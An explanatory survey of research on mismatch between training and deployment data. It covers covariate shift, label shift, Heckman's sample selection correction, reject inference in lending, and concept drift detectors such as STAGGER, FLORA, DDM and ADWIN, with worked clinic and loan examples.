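# Research on mismatch between training and deployment data before AI safety: dataset shift, covariate shift and concept drift

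## What can change between training and use

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a machine learning system learns from and the cases it is later used on. For example, spammers may change their wording after a company has trained its filter, or a hospital may adopt a diagnostic model fitted to another hospital's records. Economists worked on one form of the problem in the 1970s, and statisticians and machine learning researchers have since worked on others, often under different names. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues gave the general problem its current name in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). Since 2016, writers on AI safety have discussed a wider version as "distributional shift".

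### The assumption behind a test score

In supervised learning, a program receives examples, each an input x paired with its output y. At a clinic, x might be the facts on a patient's registration form and y whether the patient is ill. The program must use the examples to choose a function f, the predictor, that guesses y well for new inputs.

Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991), describes this set-up with three components. A generator draws inputs independently from a probability distribution p(x). A "supervisor" returns an output for each input according to p(y|x), the probability of each output given that input. A learning machine chooses a function from a set. Vapnik calls both distributions "fixed but unknown". Their product is the joint distribution p(x, y), which assigns a probability to every combination of input and output.

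A loss function L(y, f(x)) scores the predictor's mistakes, in the simplest case with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The quantity to minimise is the expected loss, or risk:

R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))]

This is the average loss over the whole joint distribution, and with the simple loss it equals the probability of an error. We cannot compute it because we don't know p(x, y), but we can compute the empirical loss, which is the average loss over the n examples at hand.

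The link between the two is the assumption that all cases, past and future, are independent draws from the same distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi explain in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* that independence means each new observation adds as much information as it can, and identical distribution means that all the observations are informative about the same thing. Given both, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. For a predictor chosen before anyone looks at the test cases, the error rate on n test cases lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 test patients and δ = 5%, this margin is about 1.4 percentage points.

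Engineers keep a separate test set because of the condition that the function be chosen beforehand. A rich enough family of functions always contains one that reproduces every training label and is wrong everywhere else, so a low loss on the training examples alone does little to show that a function will work on other examples.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any predictor and any distribution, but only if the test cases and the future cases come from the same distribution. Otherwise the inequality no longer applies, and no weaker guarantee automatically replaces it. Without further assumptions, a predictor with a 1% error rate at one hospital could have any error rate at the next, even 100%, because the second hospital's patients could all be ones on whom the predictor fails. Bousquet and colleagues state the general principle that prediction is impossible without some assumption about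 how the training data relate to the future data. Applying a test score or a predictor to a different deployment distribution therefore requires assuming that some part of the training distribution stays the same.

### Two ways to split the joint distribution

Probability theory offers two ways to take the joint distribution apart:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The left-hand version starts with how common each input is and then gives the chance of each output for that input. The right-hand version starts with how common each output is and then gives the chance of each input for that output. The choice between them is a matter of convenience for a single unchanging distribution, but it matters once something changes, because "everything else stays the same" means different things in the two versions.

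Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input). In the opening chapter of the 2009 book, Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer five years ahead from a person's recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily but not the risk for a person with given habits.

Prior probability shift, also called label shift, is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia predictor trained in August and used during an outbreak. More people have pneumonia, but it produces the same symptoms as before. p(y|x) does change, so a cough that was weak evidence of pneumonia in August becomes much stronger evidence once the disease is common.

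The rule connecting inputs and outputs can also change, which most of the literature calls concept drift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, prefer "concept shift" and illustrate it with a single numerical input whose values cluster around −2 and 2. In training, positive inputs mostly belong to class 1 and negative inputs to class 0. In deployment, inputs between −2 and 2 are likely to belong to class 1, and those outside that range to class 0. The likely class has changed for about half the cases, but the distribution of the inputs is exactly the same, so someone who monitored only the inputs would not detect the change.

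The definitions don't help when both factors change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention such shifts for completeness but say they consider them impossible to solve at present.

### One clinic, two answers

Suppose a clinic's owners want to predict whether a patient has a certain illness using only the patient's age group, young or old. Real predictors use many more inputs, but with one input that has two values, the calculation fits in a table. In the training data, 20% of patients are old. 5% of the young patients and 30% of the old patients are ill, which makes 10% overall. The owners then open a second site, where 40% of patients are old. They know the patients' ages there but not their diagnoses, and they want to know what share are ill.

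If p(y|x) is the same at both sites, young people still have a 5% risk and old people a 30% risk. At a site where 60% of people are young and 40% are old, the overall risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%.

If p(x|y) is the same instead, the ill have the same age mix at both sites, and so do the well. At the first site, 60% of the ill and about 15.6% of the well are old. If q is the share of the second site's patients who are ill, the old make up 0.6q + 0.156(1 − q) of its patients. This must equal 0.4, so q is about 55%.

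| Per 1,000 patients | Training | Deployment, p(y\|x) fixed | Deployment, p(x\|y) fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and well | 760 | 570 | 380 |
| Young and ill | 40 | 30 | 220 |
| Old and well | 140 | 280 | 70 |
| Old and ill | 60 | 120 | 330 |
| All ill | 100 | 150 | 550 |

Both deployment columns contain 600 young and 400 old patients, so the data the owners have are the same in each. With a million ages, they would know the 40% share of old patients very precisely but still have both 15% and 55% as possible answers. The gap between the two answers comes entirely from the choice of what to hold fixed.

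Unless they assume that something stayed fixed, any rate from 0% to 100% fits the data, even if the age mix did not change. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) makes the general point that when the inputs look identical in both places, the natural estimate is that performance has not changed, but the real change can be arbitrarily bad. The paper's remedy is a looser assumption, which allows the labels and a small number of the features to change together.

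The choice of assumption also affects which rule the clinic should use. On the training distribution, the best rule is to declare everyone well, which is wrong for 10% of patients. At the second site, that rule is wrong for 15% of patients under the first assumption and 55% under the second. A rule that declares old patients ill and young patients well is wrong for 18% in training, and at the second site for 31% under the first assumption and 29% under the second. The clinic should therefore switch to this rule only if the second assumption holds.

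*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even with complete knowledge of the training distribution and the deployment inputs, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in deployment can be computed if and only if the assumptions about the shift determine a unique p(y|x) there. Predicting a classifier's accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier. In the paper's example, the inputs come from two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, and the proportions of the two curves change. Every classifier there has a different error rate under covariate shift than under label shift, so no method can estimate it correctly in both cases.

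People have built useful estimators despite this, including Garg and colleagues. They choose a confidence threshold so that, on labelled data from the training distribution, the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. The share of deployment cases below the same threshold is then their estimate of the error rate in deployment. On a range of image and text benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The shifts in those benchmarks presumably have something in common that the threshold exploits, but there is no guarantee that the next shift will share it, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge.

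### Grounds for choosing

Unlabelled data can occasionally refute an assumption. If p(x|y) is fixed, the share of old patients at the second site must be between 15.6% (nobody ill) and 60% (everybody ill), so a share of 70% would refute the assumption that p(x|y) is fixed. But unlabelled data cannot confirm an assumption. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), nobody can verify such assumptions in practice, so the reasons for making them have to come from knowledge of the subject.

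Knowledge of causes is the most obvious guide to what will stay the same between training and use. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect does not depend on how common the cause is. If the input x causes the output y, p(y|x) describes the mechanism, and a change in the distribution of inputs gives no reason to expect p(y|x) to change. Often the output causes the input instead. When a person writes a 7, the intention to write that digit produces the image from which a program has to recover it, so p(x|y) describes the mechanism and is the natural distribution to hold fixed. Diagnosis from symptoms has the same form, which is why *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) uses a disease outbreak as its standard case.

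Age is not a symptom, so for the clinic this reasoning supports 15%. But the right answer depends as much on how patients come to be in the data as on the biology. 15% seems right if the second site serves an older neighbourhood. If it is a referral centre, family doctors might send it ill patients eleven times as readily as healthy ones, whatever their age. The ill and the healthy would then each keep their age mix, and the answer would be 55%, although age affects the illness exactly as before.

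A predictor can fail in deployment even when the assumption that p(y|x) stays the same is correct. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with points spaced evenly along a line. The odd-numbered points make up the training distribution and all have output 0, while the even-numbered points make up the deployment distribution and all have output 1. Each point's output is fixed, so p(y|x) never changes, and the two sets of inputs can be arbitrarily close together. The available predictors are thresholds, which output 1 to the left of some position and 0 to the right. A threshold at the far left is perfect in training and wrong on every deployment point except perhaps the first.

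The example is artificial, but it illustrates a real difficulty. A fixed p(y|x) helps only where it can be determined from the training data or some further assumption. This is easy with two age groups and plenty of patients in each, but hard with hundreds of inputs. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) studies a general form of the clinic's question: how to estimate an average output in deployment from labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment cases. Even under covariate shift, this problem has no efficient general solution without extra conditions on the function or the input distributions.

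The simplest way to tell the two scenarios apart is to collect some labels. Twenty diagnoses from randomly chosen patients at the second site would include about 3 ill patients in one scenario and about 11 in the other. Storkey, in his chapter for the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, calls it negligent to put a model into use without checking it in its actual environment, unless no check is possible, as for a pollster before an election. Much of the research on dataset shift concerns situations closer to the pollster's, where labels arrive late or cost too much, or conditions keep changing after the check.

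Researchers have developed several responses that the clinic could try. If it assumes p(y|x) has stayed the same, it can reweight its training records to match the new age mix, weighting each old patient by 2 and each young patient by 0.75. If it assumes p(x|y) has stayed the same, it can re-estimate the share of ill patients from the unlabelled ages, as in the calculation that gave 55%, and correct the predictor accordingly. If the relation between age and illness changes over time, it can refit the predictor as new diagnoses come in. It can also detect patients unlike any in its records, such as children, and send them straight to a doctor. If it cannot decide between the two scenarios, it can guard against the worst case by declaring the old ill. That rule is wrong for at most 31% of patients, while declaring everyone well could be wrong for 55%. Finally, it can reason from causes by asking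 why the second site's patients are older and which of the probabilities learned at the first site should therefore still hold.

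## Heckman's wage data and sample selection bias

In the clinic example, family doctors decide which patients reach the referral centre, so its records reflect their decisions as well as the illness. Economists met a similar problem in the 1970s when they tried to explain women's wages. A survey records a wage only for a woman who has a job, and whether she takes one depends partly on what she could earn. If women with poor offers stay at home, the recorded wages overstate what women in general could earn. They could also understate it, if the women who could earn the most also put the highest value on their time at home.

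This distortion is called sample selection bias. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that became an *Econometrica* article in 1979, remarks that most competent analysts knew about it but in practice ignored it in their estimates and added a verbal caution. Analysts can also cause it themselves, for example by following the working hours of married women over several years and keeping only those who stay married.

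### Deriving the correction

Heckman's method uses two equations. The outcome equation gives the logarithm of the wage a woman could earn:

y = xβ + u

Here x holds her known characteristics, such as education and work experience, β holds their effects, and the error u stands for everything else that affects her wage. The selection equation determines whether she works, which she does if

zγ + v > 0

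This sum is the gap between the wage she could earn and the lowest wage she would accept. Like x, z contains known characteristics, including some that x leaves out, such as how many young children she has. γ contains their effects, and v is a second error term. The known part of the sum, t = zγ, is the selection index.

In the whole population, u averages zero whatever a woman's characteristics. But the women who work all have v > −t, so their average log wage is

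E[y | x, z, works] = xβ + E[u | v > −t]

If u and v are independent, the last term is zero and selection only shrinks the sample. If they are correlated, perhaps because ambition raises both a woman's wage and her willingness to work, the term is not zero and varies with t. An ordinary regression of wages on x omits the term, so the coefficients on whichever parts of x vary with t absorb its effect. Heckman therefore treats selection bias as the familiar problem of a missing explanatory variable.

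To calculate the missing variable, he assumes that u and v have a joint normal distribution. The scale of v is arbitrary, so we can set its variance to 1. If σ is the covariance of the two errors, u averages σv among women with a given v. That leaves the average of v among women with v > −t. Integrating v times the normal density φ(v) from −t upwards gives φ(t), and dividing this by the probability of working, Φ(t), gives

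λ(t) = φ(t) / Φ(t)

This is the inverse Mills ratio. The average log wage of working women is therefore xβ + σλ(t).

A woman with t = 0 has an even chance of working. λ(0) is 0.399/0.5, or about 0.80, so if σ is 0.5, selection raises the average log wage in this group by 0.40. At t = 1, 84% of women work, λ is 0.29 and the increase is only 0.14. Suppose the first group have small children, the second have none, and children make no difference to wages. A regression on working women would still show mothers earning 0.26 more in log wages. If σ were −0.5, it would show them earning 0.26 less. Heckman warns about this second result in particular, because lower wages among working mothers could result from selection and are not necessarily evidence of discrimination.

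The researcher knows neither t nor σ, so the estimation takes two steps. The first is a probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that assumes normal errors. It uses all the women, working or not, to estimate how z affects the chance of working, which gives an estimate of λ(t) for each woman. The second step is an ordinary regression of the working women's wages on x and the estimated λ(t). The coefficient on λ(t) estimates σ, so testing whether that coefficient is zero tests for selection bias. The usual standard errors are wrong unless σ is zero, and Heckman derives replacements.

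### What changed in Heckman's data

Heckman applied the method to 1,735 white married women aged 30 to 44 from the 1967 National Longitudinal Survey, 812 of whom had worked in 1966. In the probit model of whether a woman worked, small children and a better-paid husband made her less likely to work, and education made her more likely to. Adding λ to the wage equation left the other coefficients essentially unchanged, and the coefficient on λ was only marginally significant. Women's wages are the standard illustration of selection bias, but this sample showed little of it, and Heckman judged the traditional wage equation, with no correction, to be the best.

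The correction made more difference to his estimates of how many hours women work. There he rejected the hypothesis of no selection, and the correction increased the size of every statistically significant effect. However, he found strong evidence of selection only after allowing for unmeasured traits that could have led a woman to work both in the past and now. When he treated her past work experience as given, he found little sign of it. The corrected estimates also implied that a 1% rise in wages would increase hours by about 4.5%, which Heckman thought too large.

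Heckman saw some use in uncorrected regressions, which describe how average hours differ between groups of working women. These differences combine a variable's effect on each woman's hours with its effect on who works. Someone who only wants to predict the wages of women who already have jobs has no reason to correct for selection. The correction is for questions about all women, such as what those at home could earn.

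### When the correction makes things worse

λ(t) is close to a straight line over much of its range. At five evenly spaced values of t from −1 to 1, where the chance of working rises from 16% to 84%, the correlation between t and λ(t) is −0.995. If x and z contain the same variables, t is just a weighted sum of variables already in the wage equation. The regression can then distinguish λ(t) from them only by its slight curvature, which comes from the assumption of normal errors. This near-duplication, called collinearity, makes the estimates very imprecise, and it makes them depend heavily on an assumption that few researchers have good grounds for.

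The usual remedy is a variable that affects selection but has no effect of its own on the outcome, so that λ(t) can vary while x stays the same. Such a variable is hard to find. The example above uses young children, but a critic could object that mothers choose different jobs, so children do affect wages. In criminology, Heckman's method was the most common response to selection bias. *Is the Magic Still There*, a review of that field, stresses that researchers need theoretical reasons for choosing the variable. It also describes frequent misuse, including miscalculated values of λ, wrong standard errors and applications to yes-or-no outcomes, for which the linear second step is unsuitable.

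In *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, Puhani (2000) surveyed simulation studies, in which researchers generate data from known equations and see which method recovers them. He recommends checking for collinearity before choosing a method. If there is none, it is best to estimate both equations together by maximum likelihood, although the two-step method also gives reasonable results. *Foul or Fair?* (Puhani, 1997), an earlier version of the survey, reports that when there is collinearity, the most robust of the simple methods is ordinary regression on the selected cases, or a variant called the two-part model. An uncorrected estimate is then still biased, but a corrected one can vary so much from sample to sample that it is usually further from the truth.

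Collinearity also weakens the test for selection bias. Yamagata and Orme (2005), in *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem*, found in simulations that the usual t-test on λ can be unreliable when collinearity is severe, and that non-normal errors can be mistaken for selection. A likelihood ratio test, which compares the fit of the full model with and without selection, remained powerful.

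The method is most defensible when a researcher has a credible variable for the selection equation. It then uses information that an ordinary regression leaves out, and it can address selection on unmeasured causes. Both versions are available through a single command in Stata, a statistics package. Some alternatives do not assume normal errors, but they rely even more on a good selection variable because they cannot use the curvature of λ. A researcher without such a variable can still try several values for the correlation between the two errors and see how much the answer changes.

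### Selection on inputs, outputs or both

Heckman designed his correction for linear regression, but machine learning researchers mostly wanted to train classifiers. In *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, Zadrozny (2004) restated the problem for classifiers with a variable s, which is 1 for cases in the training data and 0 for the rest. She distinguished four situations by what the chance of selection depends on. The marketing and survey examples below come from Fan, Davidson and colleagues, in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*.

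| Selection depends on | Example | Effect on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Neither x nor y | A lottery decides who enters | Fewer cases, same distribution |
| x only | A firm uses customer records to decide who gets an offer | p(x) changes, p(y\|x) does not |
| y only | People with high incomes ignore a survey about income | p(y) changes, p(x\|y) does not |
| Both x and y | A lender also relies on impressions it does not record | Any part can change |

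Selection by lottery, which depends on neither x nor y, does not bias any learner. If users then apply the classifier to the whole population, selection on x alone produces covariate shift. Selection on y alone produces prior probability shift, which gives every learner the wrong class proportions, and Zadrozny cites existing corrections for this. When selection depends on both x and y, she writes that we cannot hope to learn the rule from the selected cases unless we also have the variables that control selection, for both rejected and accepted cases.

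Zadrozny concentrated on selection that depends on x alone, which she considered the most important case in practice. This kind of selection leaves p(y|x) unchanged, so a learner that estimates p(y|x) directly should be unaffected, given enough data. She called such learners "local" and included logistic regression among them. She called a learner "global" if its result also depends on p(x). Her examples were decision trees, soft-margin support vector machines (which look for a wide gap between the classes but tolerate some errors) and naive Bayes (which treats the inputs as independent of each other within each class).

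To test this, she trained classifiers on the Adult dataset of census records, sampled so that people under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data. As the training data grew, this bias harmed logistic regression less but still harmed the support vector machine, and naive Bayes made more errors. Decision trees did very well, contrary to her analysis.

Fan and colleagues, who included Zadrozny, later revised the division, arguing that the same learner can be local on one dataset and global on another, depending on whether its family of models contains the true rule. A straight line fitted to a straight relationship is the same wherever the data lie, but the best line through a curve depends on which part of the curve the data cover. In artificial data where naive Bayes and decision trees could both represent the true rule, selection on irrelevant inputs harmed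 neither.

Fan and colleagues' evidence from real data is less clear. They trained classifiers on older newsgroup posts and tested them on newer ones, then compared the results with those from a random split. A decision tree separating posts about the Middle East from posts about guns had an error rate of 20.3% on the newer posts and 10.5% with the random split. But logistic regression's error rate changed by at most half a percentage point on each of the six tasks, and on some it fell. The unchanged class proportions also don't establish that selection depended on x alone, although Fan and colleagues infer this from them. For example, if x and y are independent coin tosses and only cases where they match enter the data, half the cases still belong to each class, but x now predicts y perfectly.

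Selection biases a classifier's test score even if it does not affect training, because the score is an average over all the inputs in the test data. Zadrozny therefore considers correcting the evaluation more important than correcting the training. She proves that when selection depends only on the input x, weighting each case by P(s = 1)/P(s = 1|x) gives the right expected loss, provided that every kind of input has some chance of selection. She tested this on records of charity donors whose average gift was 15.62, giving those in the lower income groups a 30% chance of selection and those in the higher groups 90%. Over 1,000 random selections, the plain average was consistently too high, while the weighted average centred on 15.62 and varied only slightly more. Importance weighting applies the same idea to training.

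### Rejected loan applicants

Lenders use credit scoring models to predict whether applicants will repay, but they see repayment only for the applicants they accept. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues note that a model trained on those applicants performs worse when a lender uses it to screen all applicants. Reject inference methods try to fill in the missing outcomes.

Suppose 100 applicants submit identical loan applications and a loan officer interviews them all without keeping notes. Fifty make a good impression, and 10% of them would default. The other fifty make a poor impression, and 40% of them would default, so 25% of all applicants would default. The officer accepts 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. Each group produces 4 defaults, so the lender sees 8 defaults among 50 loans, or 16%.

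Weighting on x cannot correct this figure, because all 50 borrowers have the same x. Each gets a weight of 2, and the estimate stays at 16%. If the officer had recorded the impressions, the lender could weight the first group by 1.25 and the second by 5, and get the correct rate of 25 defaults per 100 applicants. This is why Zadrozny asks for the variables that control selection. Heckman's approach is meant to work without them, by assuming a particular joint distribution for the unrecorded causes of selection and outcome.

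Chen and Åstebro (2003), in *Bound and Collapse Bayesian Reject Inference*, argue that lenders need reject inference only when acceptance depends on something related to repayment that is missing from the data. If a lender decides only by applying a formula to the answers on the application form, applicants who give the same answers have the same default risk whether or not they get a loan. But if the formula has a strict cut-off, the lender has no repayment records for applicants below it and has to extrapolate from those above it.

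*Deep Generative Models* (2019) compares several reject inference methods, including augmentation and self-learning. Augmentation gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones, so it would leave the estimate in the example above at 16%. Self-learning trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to label some rejected ones as good or bad risks, and then retrains with those labels included. The rejected applications show what kinds of people apply, but they contain no information on whether those people would have repaid.

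A fair test needs outcomes for applicants whom a lender would normally refuse. *Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection* recounts how Banasik and colleagues obtained a rare sample in which a lender had accepted almost everyone but had noted whom it would normally have accepted. This let them compare models trained on all applicants with models trained only on those the lender would normally have accepted. The models trained on all applicants were modestly better. A bivariate probit, which adapts Heckman's approach to yes-or-no outcomes, achieved only a small part of that improvement, and later experiments on the same sample suggested that augmentation made predictions worse.

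More recent work reports better results, and *Using Bayesian networks to perform reject inference* finds that its method outperforms the standard ones. A lender that wants to check such a claim on its own applicants can accept a small random share of those it would otherwise refuse. It will lose money on some of these loans but learn how such applicants repay, without assuming anything about the causes of selection.

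## Concept drift, from STAGGER to electricity prices and flu searches

Even a lender that knew the outcome of every past application could mispredict defaults in a recession, when people with the same income and debts may default more often than before. Research on concept drift deals with learners that receive examples one after another while the rule p(y|x) changes. The learner has to determine which old examples still apply, usually with no notice that the rule has changed.

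### STAGGER and its three rules

Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, give the example of a fox whose prey is brown in summer and white in winter. Their program, STAGGER, learns to sort objects into positive and negative examples of a concept. It starts with single features, such as "red" or "small", and gives each two weights. The first multiplies the odds of a positive example if the feature is present, and the second does so if it is absent. For a feature found in 30% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones, the weights are 3 and 7/9. When STAGGER makes a wrong prediction, it also tries new combinations of features, such as "small and red", and discards those that predict poorly.

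To test whether the program could follow a changing concept, Schlimmer and Granger trained it on three rules in succession. An object was a positive example if it was:

1. small and red
2. green or circular
3. medium or large

Three sizes, three colours and three shapes make 27 kinds of object. The first two rules disagree about 16 of them, and the second and third disagree about 13. If all 27 kinds are equally common, a learner that mastered the first rule and kept using it would be wrong 59% of the time after the first change. The mix of objects stays the same throughout, so a learner can detect the change only from the labels.

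STAGGER's accuracy fell after each change, but it found the new rule each time. When Schlimmer and Granger gave it more than four times as much training on each rule, it recovered much more slowly, because its weights depend on counts of past successes and failures. They wanted this behaviour, since animals also find it harder to revise something they have learned thoroughly. It would be a drawback in a forecasting system, which would adapt slowly after a long period of stability.

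The sequence became a standard test. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* lists it as one of the two most popular ways to simulate drift. The other is a moving hyperplane, where a flat boundary between two classes shifts over time.

### FLORA's adjustable window

If a learner keeps only its most recent examples, called its window, new examples don't have to outweigh a long history. But the window's size is hard to choose. A small window may hold too few examples to support a stable rule, while a large one still contains examples of the old rule long after a change. Widmer and Kubat (1994) therefore let the size vary. Their paper, *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 1996, describes a family of programs called FLORA.

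FLORA2 monitors its recent accuracy and the simplicity of its current rule. To measure simplicity, it divides the number of positive examples that the rule covers by the number of conditions in the rule. "Small and red" has two conditions, so if it covers ten positive examples in the window, the ratio is 5. The ratio drops when the program has to add many special cases to account for a few examples, which is what tends to happen when a new rule takes over. After each new example, FLORA2 adjusts the window as follows:

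| Condition | Change to the window |
|---|---|
| Ratio below 1.2, or accuracy below 70% and falling | Shrink by 20% |
| Ratio above 8 and accuracy above 70% | Shrink by one example |
| Ratio between 4 and 8 and accuracy above 70% | Keep the same size |
| Anything else | Grow by one example |

Widmer and Kubat set these thresholds by hand and thought it hopeless to look for a version without thresholds. They ran FLORA2 on the three STAGGER rules, switching to the next rule after every 40 examples. Its accuracy dropped sharply at each switch and soon climbed back towards 100%. They also simulated gradual changes, in which the share of examples following the new rule grew over up to 200 examples. FLORA2 usually regained high accuracy shortly after the transition ended.

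Some old rules come back, as the fox's winter rule does every year. FLORA3 stores its current rule whenever the situation looks stable. When it detects a possible change, it looks for a stored rule that fits the examples in the window, updates that rule on those examples, and adopts it if it is simpler than the current one. Widmer and Kubat repeated the three STAGGER rules three times in the same order, and FLORA3 generally recovered faster than FLORA2 once the rules began to recur. But it did worse when the third rule first appeared, because it sometimes wrongly reinstated an old one. It never stored exactly three rules, and in most runs it stored between four and seven.

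Noise causes a more basic problem, because a wrong label looks just like the first example of a new rule. A program that reacts quickly to change will therefore also overreact to errors. FLORA2 and FLORA3 stop using a part of their rule as soon as one example contradicts it. FLORA4 keeps a part as long as its accuracy is reliably higher than the overall frequency of the class it predicts. Widmer and Kubat describe this as a compromise, since tolerating more noise generally means responding more slowly to real change.

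### How much drift a learner can tolerate

No learner can follow a rule that switches at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example. Any guarantee therefore has to limit the changes in some way. Helmbold and Long (1994), whose results Widmer and Kubat summarise, allow the rule to change after every example, but only slightly. Let Δ be the probability that two successive rules disagree on a random example, and ε the highest error rate we are willing to accept. Helmbold and Long give an algorithm that achieves this error rate provided that

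Δ ≤ c ε² / (d ln(1/ε))

Here c is a constant and d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of possible rules is.

A rough argument gives the formula. To learn a fixed rule with error ε, a learner needs a window of about (d/ε) ln(1/ε) examples. While it collects them, the rule drifts by up to Δ per example, and the total drift must not exceed about ε, so Δ can be at most about ε divided by the length of the window. Reducing the target error from 10% to 5% cuts the tolerable drift to about a fifth. For two simple families of rules, Helmbold and Long also prove that no algorithm can tolerate drift greater than a constant times ε²/n, where n is the number of inputs, so there is limited room for a better algorithm.

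The STAGGER rules change far too much for this guarantee to apply. FLORA is designed instead for large changes separated by stable periods. Nobody can guarantee a low error rate at every moment under such drift, so the aim is to recover quickly after each change.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, prove a guarantee that does not require the data to follow any probability distribution. Their learner combines the forecasts of n predictors, called experts, over T rounds. The guarantee compares the learner with someone who knows in hindsight which expert to follow in each round and switches k times. After each round, the learner reduces the weights of the experts that forecast badly, then moves a small fixed share of every expert's weight to the others. This leaves an expert that has done badly for a long time with enough weight to recover quickly when conditions start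 to suit it.

Suppose the forecasts are probabilities and the loss in each round is −ln of the probability given to what actually happened. If the share is k/(T − 1), the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best sequence of experts by at most

ln n + k ln(n − 1) + (T − 1) H(k/(T − 1))

where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). The first term is the cost of not knowing the first expert, the second is the cost of not knowing which expert follows at each switch, and the third is the cost of not knowing when the switches occur. With 10 experts, 10,000 rounds and 5 switches, the bound is about 56. Predicting 50% for a yes-or-no event costs 0.69, so this equals the loss from about 80 coin-toss guesses. But the guarantee is only relative to the experts. If none of them predicts well after a change, the learner may not either.

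### Two drift detectors

The methods above adapt continually or use rules of thumb to guess when a change has happened. A drift detector instead uses a statistical test, and it can work with almost any learner. *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which monitors the learner's mistakes.

After i cases, let p be the share that the learner has got wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the standard deviation of p is

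s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

While the rule stays the same, p should fall or level off as the learner gets more examples. DDM records p and s at the point where p + s is lowest, as p_min and s_min. It warns when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min. The learner then starts again, using only the examples since the warning. If p + s falls back before reaching the drift level, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

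For example, if the lowest error rate is 0.10 after 900 cases, s_min is √(0.09/900) = 0.01, so the warning threshold is 0.12 and the drift threshold is 0.13. Suppose the rule then changes and the learner's error rate jumps to 0.30. On average, the warning comes after about 47 more cases and the drift signal after about 100. The new model starts with the roughly 50 cases between the two.

Because p averages over every case since the last restart, DDM takes longer to detect a change after a long stable period. If the lowest error rate of 0.10 came after 9,000 cases instead of 900, DDM would take about 290 cases to detect the same jump to 30%. The thresholds would be tighter, but the new mistakes would have to raise an average taken over ten times as many cases.

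Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which avoids most of this delay by comparing recent cases with older ones. It takes a series of numbers between 0 and 1, such as 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct prediction. Every time a new number arrives, ADWIN considers the possible ways to cut its window into an older part with n₀ numbers and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by at least ε_cut for any cut, it discards old data and checks again. The threshold is

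ε_cut = √( (1/2m) ln(4n/δ) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n is the length of the whole window, and the user chooses δ, the tolerated probability of a false alarm.

Bifet and Gavaldà proved that if the true average has stayed the same throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at a given step is at most δ. They also proved that if some cut separates an older and a newer part whose true averages differ by more than 2ε_cut, ADWIN shrinks the window to the newer part or less with probability at least 1 − δ. Checking every cut in a long window is slow, so they also developed a version that stores a compressed summary of the window.

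With δ = 0.05, ADWIN needs about 170 cases to detect the jump from 10% to 30%, whether 900 or 9,000 stable cases came before. It is therefore slower than DDM after a short stable period and faster after a long one. ADWIN's proof and DDM's formula for s both require the numbers to be independent, which matters for the electricity data below.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets, with three types of learner. On the STAGGER rules, it reduced a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2% and a decision tree's from 26.5% to 1.6%. It made little difference to a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, on most of the datasets. They also ran DDM on the Adult census data, which Zadrozny used in her experiments on selection bias. The records all come from one point in time, so they should contain no drift, and DDM with a decision tree detected none.

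The absence of false alarms on one dataset is weak evidence that a drift detector rarely raises them. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) report that drift detectors miss few changes but still tend to raise many false alarms. A false alarm can be harmful because the learner then discards examples that are still valid.

### Voting among old and new models

An ensemble, a group of models that vote, is a less drastic way to forget because it can reduce an old model's influence without discarding everything learned from old data. It also suits the practical constraints of data streams, which Brzezinski and Stefanowski describe as limited memory, short processing times and only one pass over the examples.

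Street and Kim (2001) proposed the Streaming Ensemble Algorithm (SEA), which trains a new decision tree on each block of examples. Once the ensemble is full, a new tree can enter only by replacing a weaker one. All the trees have equal votes, which makes SEA slow to respond to a sudden change. If it has 25 trees and replaces one per block, the trees trained after the change need at least 13 blocks to form a majority.

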